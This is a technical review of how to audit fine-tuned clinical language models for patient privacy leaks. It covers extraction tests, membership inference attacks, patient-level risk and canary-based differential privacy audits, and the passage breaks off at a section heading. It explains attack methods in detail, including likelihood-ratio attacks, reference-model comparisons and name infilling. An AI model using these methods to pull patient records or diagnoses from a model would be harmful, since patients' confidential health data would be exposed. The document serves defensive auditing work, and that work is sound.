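Boutet, Magnana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* that exact matching overlooks imperfect copies and so can create the illusion that nothing is extractable. If a note contains "started on warfarin 5 mg for AF" and the model outputs "commenced warfarin 5 mg for atrial fibrillation", an exact test records no leak. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they also used measures that allow for differences in wording. Hayes and colleagues extend their own definition to any continuation within a chosen distance of the true text, but applying it takes a lot of computation because so many texts qualify.

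A model can also disclose patient information without repeating any wording from the note. To catch such disclosures, Ronaghi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, judge whether each output disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis they assembled 400 patients, half from the training data and half from outside it. Within each half, the patients with and without the diagnosis were about equal in number and similar in age, sex and number of notes. The researchers scored the attack by AUROC, the chance that the outputs point more strongly to the diagnosis for a patient who has it than for one who doesn't, which is 0.5 for guessing.

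An attacker who knew only public details scored close to that. One who knew the patient's name, date of birth and last appointment details scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Averaged over the six diagnoses, the score was 0.22 higher for training patients than for unseen ones, which is strong evidence that the information came from the notes. The scores cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. On average, only about a third did for abortion or HIV, so the attack often produced nothing useful. But when an attacker with these details got an output that attributed HIV to a patient, it was always right. Nearly half the patients in that test had HIV, so an attacker working through an ordinary patient list should expect more false alarms.

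Exact matching can also exaggerate a leak by counting harmless text. In the same study, 45% of the passages the model copied word for word appeared in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The hospital could run exact matching for every patient, discount passages many patients share, and check a smaller sample for paraphrased disclosures. Clinicians should check some of the judging model's decisions, since its mistakes would otherwise affect the leak rate.

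### Audits of medical models

An early audit of a clinical model found very little leakage. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words, on a public database of intensive-care notes. The database had no real patient names, so they inserted names from US census data. They then gave the model each of 27,906 patients' names and had it rate possible diagnoses. Its ratings scored 0.61 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. Ranking the diagnoses by how common they were, ignoring the name, scored 0.93. Adding the patient's name to every sentence of the training notes barely helped the attack.

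This study provides little evidence about the example hospital's model, though a vendor might cite it as reassurance. Only about a tenth of the notes contained any part of the patient's name, and BERT was not built to generate text. Lehman and colleagues describe their attacks as simple, do not rule out that better ones would succeed, and advise caution about releasing models trained on identifiable notes.

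Li and colleagues tested models much closer to the hospital's. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale New Haven Health, teaching them to list a patient's diagnoses from the history and laboratory results. They used LoRA, and kept the version that performed best on held-out records. Then they prompted the models with the opening of each training record and counted how often the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of it. For Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the results were:

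| Prompt length (tokens) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% |
| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |

In 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned model, the researchers also found 3,192 identifiers that matched the patient's record. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. They then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family circumstances. A hospital that uses the same kind of software to score its audit will therefore undercount leaked details.

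This is good evidence that an ordinary, fairly careful fine-tuning recipe can produce a model that reproduces patient records, but weaker evidence of how much such a model leaks. The baseline is the same model before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned the hospital's phrasing. A fine-tuned model would probably produce more of that phrasing even for patients outside the training data, so some of the rise from 7% to 28% may have nothing to do with individual records. The study also counts clinicians' names as identifiers, so some of the 901 names may not be patients'. On the other hand, Li and colleagues did not try attacks designed to extract as much as possible, which might have found more.

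Early stopping avoided only some of the memorisation in their second model, a medical version of Llama 3. Memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while performance on held-out records kept improving until the seventh. With 100-token prompts, the memorisation rate was 7.5% at the seventh epoch and 11.6% at the tenth.

A hospital might hope to avoid the problem by never training the model to write identifiers. If patients' names appear in the input $x$ of the fine-tuning formula but not in the output $y$, training doesn't directly reward the model for learning them. Szep and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans that contained no names. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name in the original summary and checked whether it produced that name.

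With greedy decoding, a small version of Llama 3 produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the testers also supplied the first letter of the name, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, though both totals came from only 15 distinct names. When they repeated the training with different random starting points, the count varied widely, averaging about 46 with a standard deviation of about 26. An audit of one training run is a poor guide to another, even with the same data and settings, so the hospital needs to audit the exact weights it plans to share.

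The same study shows that a raw count can be misleading. The researchers also counted names that appeared anywhere in the summaries, whether or not they belonged at that point in the text. The original model, before any training on the summaries, produced 1,940 such matches, and the fine-tuned model produced 1,604. Many of those 1,604 were probably just common German names rather than leaks. Fine-tuning did make this model assign higher probabilities to the true names, so it learned something about them even though they were kept out of the outputs. For the largest models in the study, though, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names that testers could extract. The evidence supports treating names in inputs as a real risk, but a smaller and less predictable one than names in the text a model learns to write.

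### How much the attacker must already know

In Li and colleagues' table, the attacker with the best results already had 500 tokens of the record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, built their audit around this issue. They studied a model trained on sequences of medical codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, with no free text, and proposed six tests:

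- whether the records it generates resemble the patient's real one
- whether it generates a sensitive diagnosis that the testers removed from the prompt
- whether its internal representation of a patient reveals such a diagnosis
- whether it reveals that the patient was in the training data
- whether its answer changes when the testers alter personal details such as age
- whether some groups, such as patients with rare diagnoses, are at greater risk

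An attacker who knew only a patient's age learned almost nothing. Scores for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health conditions ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, and no patient reached the threshold for flagging a disclosure, which was a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of generated records. When the attacker had the first 50 codes of a patient's record, the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. The test then flagged mental health conditions for 202 patients, and about 72% of those flags were correct.

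More codes also give the model more clinical clues, so this rise does not prove memorisation. In one case, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and 31% of the generated records included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard the second case as more suspicious because nothing in the prompt clearly pointed to the diagnosis. To distinguish memorisation from clinical inference, they change the patient's age and check whether the prediction disappears. This test is helpful but not decisive, because the true risk of many conditions depends on age. Ronaghi and colleagues' comparison with similar unseen patients separates the two more directly.

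Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of both studies, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack poses very little risk if it requires the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone who already has that much of the record has little need of the model. This is a fair objection to audits that report a high extraction rate without disclosing that the testers supplied much of the record. A sensible way to read any result is therefore to compare the information the attacker supplied with the information the model revealed.

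Some attacks remain serious by that standard. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, testers gave the model appointment details that contained no medical information, and 96% of the outputs contained text copied from the patient's notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, so an attacker who knows about one visit could learn about others. The study is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the researchers trained the model for three epochs on complete, identifiable notes and included only patients with sensitive diagnoses.

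An attacker who has most of a patient's chart may still lack important details, such as the patient's name. Nakamura and colleagues warned of an attack that restores the names missing from de-identified notes. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests this kind of attack on models that fill in blanks using the text on both sides. After fine-tuning on the Enron emails, one model could restore 40.5% of the email addresses that the researchers had blanked out, up from 1.4% before. For telephone numbers, the rate rose from 0.3% to 28.9%. These rates may not carry over to the hospital's model, which writes from left to right. However, an attacker with its weights could insert candidate names into a note and see which one makes the whole text most probable. If the hospital has ever released de-identified notes, its audit should include this attack.

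### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the hospital tests 3,000 randomly chosen patients, using all of their notes, and extracts nothing. Call a patient exposed if the attack would work on them. If a fraction $q$ of all patients were exposed, the chance that a random 3,000 would include none of them is about $(1-q)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The 95% upper bound is about 0.1%, or 50 of the hospital's 50,000 patients. Dividing 3 by the number of patients tested gives nearly the same answer. The bound means that if 50 or more patients were exposed, an audit of this size would have found at least one of them about 95% of the time. The true number of exposed patients may be zero.

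An expert working under HIPAA might accept 0.1% as very small. That figure is much less useful for the European test, which covers every patient. If a model exposed five people, as in the previous section's example, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 73% chance of missing all five, as the table shows.

| Patients tested, with no leak found | Exposed patients that could remain (95% bound) | Chance of missing all of five exposed patients |
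|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 500 | 97% |
| 3,000 | About 50 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 33% |
| 25,000 | 4 | 3% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0% |

These figures apply only if the testers choose patients at random and try every note for each one. If they try a single note per patient, the 0.1% bound applies to notes, which means up to 600 of the hospital's 600,000 notes, and those could belong to 600 different people. The hospital can improve on a random sample by first testing everyone it has reason to worry about, such as patients with rare diagnoses or unusually long charts, and then sampling from the rest.

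If an audit finds one exposed patient among 3,000, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%, or 80 patients. Any claim that the model does not leak would also be false.

### Leaks that the attack misses

All of these bounds count only patients on whom the testers' own attack would work. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment with the smaller model, greedy decoding found about a seventh of what repeated sampling could extract. If the hospital's audit used greedy decoding and missed leaks at the same rate, the bound of 50 patients could rise to about 350 for an attacker who sampled repeatedly. Testing all 50,000 patients would remove the sampling error, but the hospital still would not know how many leaks its attack had missed.

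New attacks find leaks that older ones miss. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes one that alters a model's internal signals as it writes. Adding this method to a simple existing attack on fine-tuned models recovered more personal data in 15 of 18 cases, with up to 7,310 additional items. Much of what the combined attack found differed from what earlier attacks had found. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the partner would have.

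The wording of prompts also affects how much an audit recovers. Xompero and Zanzotto (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* that attacks could still succeed with translated prompts, but recovery dropped sharply when the original wording changed, even within the same language. Testers who write their own questions about patients may therefore find much less than an attacker who has a fragment of a real note. The hospital has the real notes, so it can test with both kinds of prompt.

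The hospital can also check that its audit can find a leak. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* describes a model that was deliberately overtrained on the coded records of 1,000 patients. Given enough of a training patient's record, the model reproduced the next part almost perfectly, while its accuracy on unseen patients stayed low. The hospital could overtrain a copy of its own model the same way and audit that copy first. If the audit found nothing, the testers would know their method was faulty. Passing this check gives only modest reassurance, because heavy memorisation is much easier to detect than the traces that careful training leaves.

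The most convincing null result would therefore come from testing every patient with several attacks, at each level of knowledge an attacker might plausibly have, on the exact weights the partner will receive. Even then, the hospital could not quantify the chance that a better attack would succeed.

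## Membership tests on individual patients

Training on a patient's notes can change a model in ways that an attacker can detect even if the model never reproduces the notes. A membership test measures that change, so it can detect smaller effects of training than an extraction audit can. Researchers have used membership tests to estimate the risk to each patient separately, and their results undermine any attestation based on the average risk across patients.

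### Choosing between two hypotheses

Suppose an attacker has a patient's note, $x$, and wants to know whether the hospital's training data, $D$, included it. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, write this as a choice between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: x \notin D \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_1: x \in D$$

The attacker starts with a score from the model, such as the average log-probability of the note's tokens. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text from their training data. But a routine note full of stock phrases will score high on almost any clinical model, and an unusual note may score low even if the model was trained on it. Early attacks compared every record with the same threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each record works much better, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses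 are Misleading* (2024).

The likelihood-ratio attack does this with reference models, which the attacker trains to imitate the hospital's. Half of them have the note in their training data and half do not. The attacker collects each model's score for the note, fits one normal curve to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores, and then takes the score $s$ from the hospital's real model and calculates

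$$\log \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A positive result means that the score is more typical of models trained with the note. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also describes a version that needs less compute. It uses only "out" models and measures how unusual $s$ would be among them.

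The attacker then chooses how large the ratio must be before declaring that a record was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. False positives matter a lot when few candidates are in the training data. If an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 were in the data, an attack with a 20% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate will correctly flag about 2 people and wrongly flag about 10.

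The area under the curve (AUC), which Ronaghi and colleagues used for diagnoses, summarises performance across all thresholds. For a membership test, it is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 again means guessing.

### When membership reveals a diagnosis

If everyone in a model's training data shares a condition, showing that a person's record was in the data reveals that the person had the condition. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who can show that a person's results were in the training data has learned that the person had cancer.

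Membership may reveal little when a model is trained on a broad population. Ben Glocker, one of the study's authors, makes this point in Ntumba's account of the work for Imperial College London, and he counts models from a single hospital, such as the example hospital's model, among the more sensitive ones.

However, the standard test gives the attacker the patient's record. Someone who holds one of the hospital's notes already knows that the hospital treated the patient, so they learn almost nothing new from a successful attack on a model trained on all its patients. The attack does more harm when the record doesn't show what the training patients have in common. For example, an insurer with a customer's blood results could use the immunotherapy model to discover a cancer that the results alone would not show.

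An attacker may also manage without the exact record. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on emails, Reddit comments and news articles, and kept back a tenth of each contributor's texts for the attacker. The attack averages a log-ratio over $m$ of these unused texts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_{\theta}(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

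Here $p_{\theta}$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for a text and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's. The attack was almost perfect in some settings. It worked best on people who had contributed a lot of text or whose text was unusual, and it was more effective when features such as an email signature recurred across a person's texts.

Patients don't write their own notes, so the attack may work less well on patient records. But a medical history that clinicians copy from note to note could identify a patient much as a signature does. The hospital could test for this by withholding one note per patient from the training data and using it as the attacker's sample.

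### Near-perfect attacks on some patients

Knolle and colleagues (*Nature*, June 2026) audited diagnostic models at the level of individual patients. They used two clinical datasets of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin images, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each of the seven datasets, they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so that each patient's data was used to train 100 models and left out of the other 100.

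This design lets the auditor calculate an AUC for a single record. If $m_1$ and $v_1$ are the mean and variance of its scores in the models trained on it, and $m_0$ and $v_0$ are those in the other models, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_0}}$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the distance $d$ on the standard normal curve into a probability. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 2.33 apart, the AUC is 0.95. Each patient's score is the highest among their records, because recognising any one record reveals that the patient was in the data. The researchers kept each patient's records together when they drew the random halves, because drawing records individually in early trials had made patients with several similar records look safer than they were.

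When the researchers pooled all the records in the usual way, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, some with scores close to 1.0, even though the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting and kept the version of each model that performed best on unseen data.

In the emergency department data, the attack still worked on some patients when the attacker had only basic facts from their records, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. A relative or an ambulance crew might know most of these.

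Larger models exposed more patients. On the skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share of patients who did was 1 in 10,000 for a larger network of the same kind, 1 in 1,000 for a vision transformer (a bigger and newer design), and 1 in 10 for that transformer with images twice as wide. The last increase seems to come from the more detailed images, since the design was the same. The transformer had also trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs before the skin images, so it is the study's closest parallel to a fine-tuned language model. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so these figures treat each image as a separate patient. Larger models also increased the risk on one set of chest X-rays, although the attack was less successful there overall.

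Some groups of patients appeared far more often than expected among the most vulnerable 1% of records:

| Dataset | Group | Excess among the most vulnerable 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Patients with Medicaid insurance | +126% |
| Emergency department | Black patients | +31% |
| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | +18% |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of malignancy | +1,179% |
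| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% |

The mammogram models learned to predict breast density without tumour findings as labels, but images with suspicious findings were still almost 13 times as common as expected. Small groups tended to be at greater risk, though the correlation was weak to moderate, plausibly because a model can learn common cases from many patients but rare ones from only a few. The patients with the most sensitive diagnoses may therefore also be the easiest to detect.

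Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models as an outsider might. They used a newer likelihood-ratio attack that needs only one or two reference models. Their single reference was another public model, trained on X-rays from a third source. The attack required no training, could run on an ordinary computer, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The records from outside each model's training data came from a different hospital, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an image came from. A real attacker would also benefit from such differences, but they make the AUCs weaker evidence that the models memorised individuals.

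In another set of runs, the researchers trained models on the electrocardiograms and mammograms with differential privacy (DP). A DP guarantee implies an upper limit on the AUC of any membership attack. Stronger guarantees reduced the risk to patients, and in most runs every score stayed within the limit, but at ε = 1 some patients exceeded it. The guarantee covered one record at a time and many patients had contributed several, so a patient's score could exceed the limit without contradicting the mathematics. Sampling error may also account for some of the excess. With 200 models, the estimated AUC for a record whose true AUC is 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, and a strong guarantee puts the limit not far above 0.5.

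A second statistical problem affects the whole study. Jälkö and colleagues show that models trained on random halves of one fixed dataset are too similar because their training data overlaps. This makes the two curves too narrow and inflates the AUC. Their simplest correction would reduce a score of 0.95 to about 0.88, and one of 0.99 to 0.95. They did not reanalyse the *Nature* data, and the correction overcorrected in one of their own experiments. The count of patients above 0.95 is therefore probably somewhat too high. The central finding still holds, because the correction leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and the most exposed patients would still score far above 0.5. Jälkö and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which an attack, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, had a true positive rate of 99.9% for one record and 4% on average.

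### Fine-tuned language models

All of these models were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not language models. Knolle and colleagues expect their method to work on generative models with little change, but leave that to future research. Existing studies of language models mostly report averages over texts, so they can show whether membership leaks but not how much the risk varies between patients.

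Vendors sometimes cite studies in which membership attacks on large pretrained models performed poorly. The most thorough is *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 4,000 reference models and ran the likelihood-ratio attack on models with up to a billion weights. The attack's AUC never reached 0.7 under typical pretraining conditions, with one pass over a very large dataset.

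The most important differences between fine-tuning and pretraining are that fine-tuning uses smaller datasets and passes over them repeatedly. In the same study, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. The researchers also found that examples from late in training were easier to detect, and fine-tuning on a hospital's notes takes place after all of pretraining.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked a model fine-tuned to answer questions about intensive-care and other hospital records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs that were in its training data with 10,000 that were not. Using only the model's average probability for each answer, they got an AUC of 0.54 and identified 1.5% of the training pairs at a 1% false positive rate, barely better than guessing.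 Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference.

But this attack used no reference model, and stronger attacks on other models suggest that having one makes a large difference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use the model before fine-tuning as the reference. Their attack considers only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Training on a text affects these tokens most, so the correct token will often have become more probable even where the model still gets it wrong. The score is the total increase in log-probability at these positions divided by the total decrease. The attack runs each text once through each model and requires no training.

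The table compares results on different models and data. The rows for news articles use the same model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Training data | Fine-tuning | Attack | AUC | Training texts found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions (Nemecek and colleagues) | Clinical question answering | Average probability | 0.54 | 1.5% |
| News articles (Ilić and colleagues) | LoRA | Average probability | 0.58 | 1.9% |
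| News articles (Ilić and colleagues) | LoRA | Wrongly predicted tokens | 0.84 | 17.6% |
| News articles (Ilić and colleagues) | Full | Wrongly predicted tokens | 0.999 | 99.0% |

The simple attack did almost as badly on the news model as on the clinical one, but the better attack found about nine times as many of the news model's training texts. The low clinical score may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a safe model. The published figures are not enough to tell which, and Nemecek and colleagues describe their study as work in progress.

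The partner in the example can run the stronger attack, because the hospital started from a public model. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested this advantage on language models that fill in blanks. The attack reached average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 on two fine-tuned models when it could consult the originals, and 0.61 and 0.64 when it could not. Good attacks are still possible without access to the weights. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that places related text in the prompt and measures how much it helps the model predict the target text. The related text should help less if the target was in the training data, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the target. This attack beat earlier ones that work without the weights.

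LoRA clearly reduces membership leakage in these experiments, but the amount varies. Using the same attack, Ilić and colleagues identified 1.5% of the training texts of a small model fine-tuned with LoRA on the news articles, and 46.7% of those of Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA on a different news collection. They used one LoRA configuration throughout and kept the version of each model with the best validation performance, so the leakage occurred despite early stopping.

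The closest evidence on medical text comes from a study of LoRA by Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*. The study fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 3,000 short passages describing drug side effects, taken from case reports and other medical literature. The attack compared each passage's probability under the fine-tuned and original models. After three epochs, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.83, depending on the rank and on which matrices the training adjusted. Llama 2 uses four kinds of matrix to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. Adjusting one kind, the value matrices, leaked the most, with an AUC of 0.80 even at rank 1. A hospital could avoid adjusting them, but earlier work on LoRA found them among the most useful for performance. Leakage increased with rank up to about 50, then levelled off.

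These passages averaged only 36 tokens and came from published literature. Hospital notes are longer and more repetitive, and no one has measured whether the same attack works better or worse on them. The study does show that when a model is fine-tuned on medical text with LoRA, an attack can still identify training passages much more reliably than guessing, so using LoRA is not by itself proof of safety.

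High membership scores do not mean that an attacker can extract the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that their attack rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were in the training set. To have a 90% chance of extracting even the most exposed of these, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts. The hospital's model could therefore pass a strict extraction audit and still fail a membership test.

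### What an average can hide and what a patient-level audit costs

Suppose that an attack identifies 50 of the hospital's 50,000 patients perfectly and can only guess about the rest. The average AUC across patients is

$$\frac{50 \times 1.0 + 49{,}950 \times 0.5}{50{,}000} = 0.5005$$

No realistic test could distinguish this from 0.5. The hospital could truthfully report that the attack performed no better than chance on average, even though all 50 of those patients were exposed. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more informative, but Jälkö and colleagues prove that pooled rates are also averages over the individual ones. If the hospital promises something to each patient, its attestation therefore needs a separate result for each of them.

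The method in the *Nature* study needs about 200 training runs, compared with 50,000 for the EDPB's ideal comparison, because each run provides evidence about every patient. The other patients also differ from model to model, but those differences are random and largely average out over the 100 models trained with a given patient's data and the 100 trained without it.

Even so, 200 fine-tuning runs are expensive. Knolle and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would take about 900 hours on a single A100, a GPU common in data centres, but most of their models had only 1.5 million weights. Suppose the hospital's model has 8 billion weights and trains on half of the 1.6 billion tokens for three epochs. By a standard rule of thumb, each run would take roughly 80 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, so the full audit would need about 16,000 GPU hours. A large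 vendor could afford this for an important product, but a hospital might not, and either would have to repeat the audit after changing the data or the training method.

Checks that take less computation lose the detail about individual patients. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that attacks succeed more often when a model predicts its training data much better than unseen data. The hospital can measure that gap with almost no computation, and a large gap is a good reason to stop training earlier. But because the gap is an average, a small one can still hide the same 50 patients.

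A patient-level audit also describes the training method rather than the particular model the partner will receive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found that the membership result for a single example could easily flip when they reshuffled the training data. The hospital can also attack the final model, reusing the 200 models as reference models and patients held out of training as the comparison group. This gives only one result per patient, so the hospital can count how many training patients the attack flags but can't reliably tell which of them would be safe.

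The hospital would also have to set its threshold high enough to allow for chance variation. With 600,000 notes and a standard error of 0.04, a few scores would reach nearly 0.7 by chance even if the model leaked nothing, so a promise that no patient scores above 0.6 would fail. The hospital could more reasonably attest that a named attack, run on 200 models trained by the same method, gave no patient a score above 0.8. This attestation would apply to each patient, but only for that attack.

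## Canary tests with invented records

When an extraction audit or a membership test succeeds, testers must still determine whether the model learned about a patient from the notes or would have guessed the same information anyway. That requires comparison patients or many extra training runs. Canary tests avoid this problem because nothing in other patients' charts predicts an invented patient's random record number. However, results for invented records are harder to apply to real patients.

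### Planting canaries and measuring exposure

Suppose the hospital writes discharge notes for 1,000 invented patients, each with a random nine-digit record number. It flips a coin for each note, adds the roughly 500 that get heads to the real notes, and fine-tunes the model as usual. Testers then check whether the model gives higher probabilities to the planted notes than to the ones left out. Because the hospital chose the planted notes at random, a consistent difference between the two groups comes from training on the planted notes.

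Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for this called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all secrets the hospital could have planted, and the rank is the true secret's position when the testers sort that set from most to least probable under the model. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a canary whose number ranks first has the highest possible exposure, $\log_2(10^9)$, or about 29.9. If its number ranks millionth, the exposure is about 10. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

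A number the model has never seen could land anywhere in the ranking. Such numbers have a median exposure of 1, and about one in a thousand will reach 10 by chance, so the testers need the unplanted canaries for comparison.

Scoring a billion candidates for every canary would take too long, so Carlini and colleagues suggest scoring a random sample and counting how many candidates score better than the true secret. A sample of a million cannot measure an exposure above about 20, so for higher values they fit a curve to the sample's scores and extrapolate. In one experiment they checked this by scoring all billion candidates, and the curve fitted almost perfectly.

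That experiment used a small model trained on financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After training, the true number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But greedy decoding would have missed the leak, because the model's most probable first digit was 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, also compares probabilities to catch slight memorisation that doesn't appear in generated text.

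A vendor that reports an exposure score also needs to report the maximum possible score, because the same score can indicate different amounts of leakage. A score of 19.9 is a complete leak if the secret is a six-digit number, but if the secret has nine digits, an attacker still has about a thousand candidates to try.

The amount of training data makes a large difference to how readily a model memorises canaries. Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Its model was trained on about a billion word sequences, and canaries planted once showed no sign of memorisation. Even those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a canary planted once was already 1,000 times more likely than chance, and one planted four times was fully memorised. The hospital's 600,000 notes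 are much closer in number to the translation data than to the Smart Compose data, although each note is far longer than a sentence.

Canaries can also help a hospital choose training settings. Carlini and colleagues trained a language model many times with different settings and found that versions with similar accuracy differed greatly in how strongly they had memorised the same canary. A hospital could run the same comparison on trial models and choose the settings that lead to the least memorisation while still giving good performance.

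### From correct guesses to a bound on epsilon

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to turn canary results into a statement about ε, the main number in a DP guarantee. The testers score every canary, guess that those with the highest scores were planted and those with the lowest were not, and may abstain on the rest. If the training process satisfies DP with a given ε, and δ is zero, the chance that any one guess is right is at most

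$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

The highest possible chance of correctly guessing whether a canary was in the training data is 50% at ε = 0 and 73% at ε = 1. The guesses are not independent, because all the canaries share one training run. Steinke and colleagues proved that testers can still calculate an upper limit on the number of correct guesses as if each guess were an independent flip of a coin with this bias. Earlier audits needed hundreds of training runs or more.

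Suppose the testers get 600 of 1,000 guesses right. They look for the ε at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

$$P\left[\text{Binomial}\left(1000,\ \tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge 600\right] = 0.05$$

The solution is a success rate of about 57.4%, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.30. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least 0.30.

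If the testers get all 1,000 right, the equation becomes $p^{1000} = 0.05$. That gives a success rate of about 99.7% and an ε of about 5.8, the highest value that 1,000 canaries can produce. For $m$ canaries the maximum is roughly $\ln(m/3)$, or 3.5 for 100 canaries and 8.1 for 10,000. A reader might mistake "ε of at least 5.8" for a middling result, even though the testers had identified every canary.

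The test gives a lower bound on ε, which is easily mistaken for an upper bound. A low score does not establish that a model is private, because a training process that scores 0.30 might have an ε of 10, or no finite ε at all. The score rules out only values below 0.30. If a vendor claims an ε below that bound, the claim is very probably false because of an error in either the analysis or the code.

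The test can also miss a serious leak if the testers guess on every canary. Suppose the model memorises 50 of the 500 planted canaries so strongly that they stand out, but the testers cannot tell which of the other 950 canaries were planted. They would get about 526 of 1,000 guesses right on average. They need 527 to rule out an ε of zero, so they would report no evidence of leakage about half the time. If they guessed only on the 50 highest scores and abstained on the rest, they would get all 50 right and report an ε of at least 2.8. They should decide how many guesses to make before they see the answers, since choosing the most striking result afterwards would invalidate the confidence level.

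One-run audits often find an ε much lower than the theoretical limit. Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier trained with DP and found an ε of at least 1.8, where the theory allowed up to 4. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on a similar model with a theoretical limit of 8. The original method found about 3.3, a later one 4.7 and the paper's new method 6.7. The new method keeps each canary's numerical score, which the others reduce to a yes-or-no guess, but it needs access to the internal calculations at every training step. The hospital could record those calculations, but the partner would receive only the finished weights.

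Part of the gap comes from the statistics. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original method gives tight results only when δ is zero, but δ is not zero in the usual way of training models with DP. Under some settings, the original method gives no meaningful result. The paper's alternative analysis uses the same kind of guesses and closed the gap for several standard algorithms. Two auditors could therefore report different values of ε from identical canary results, so the hospital needs to name the statistical method as well as the attack.

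### Interference between canaries
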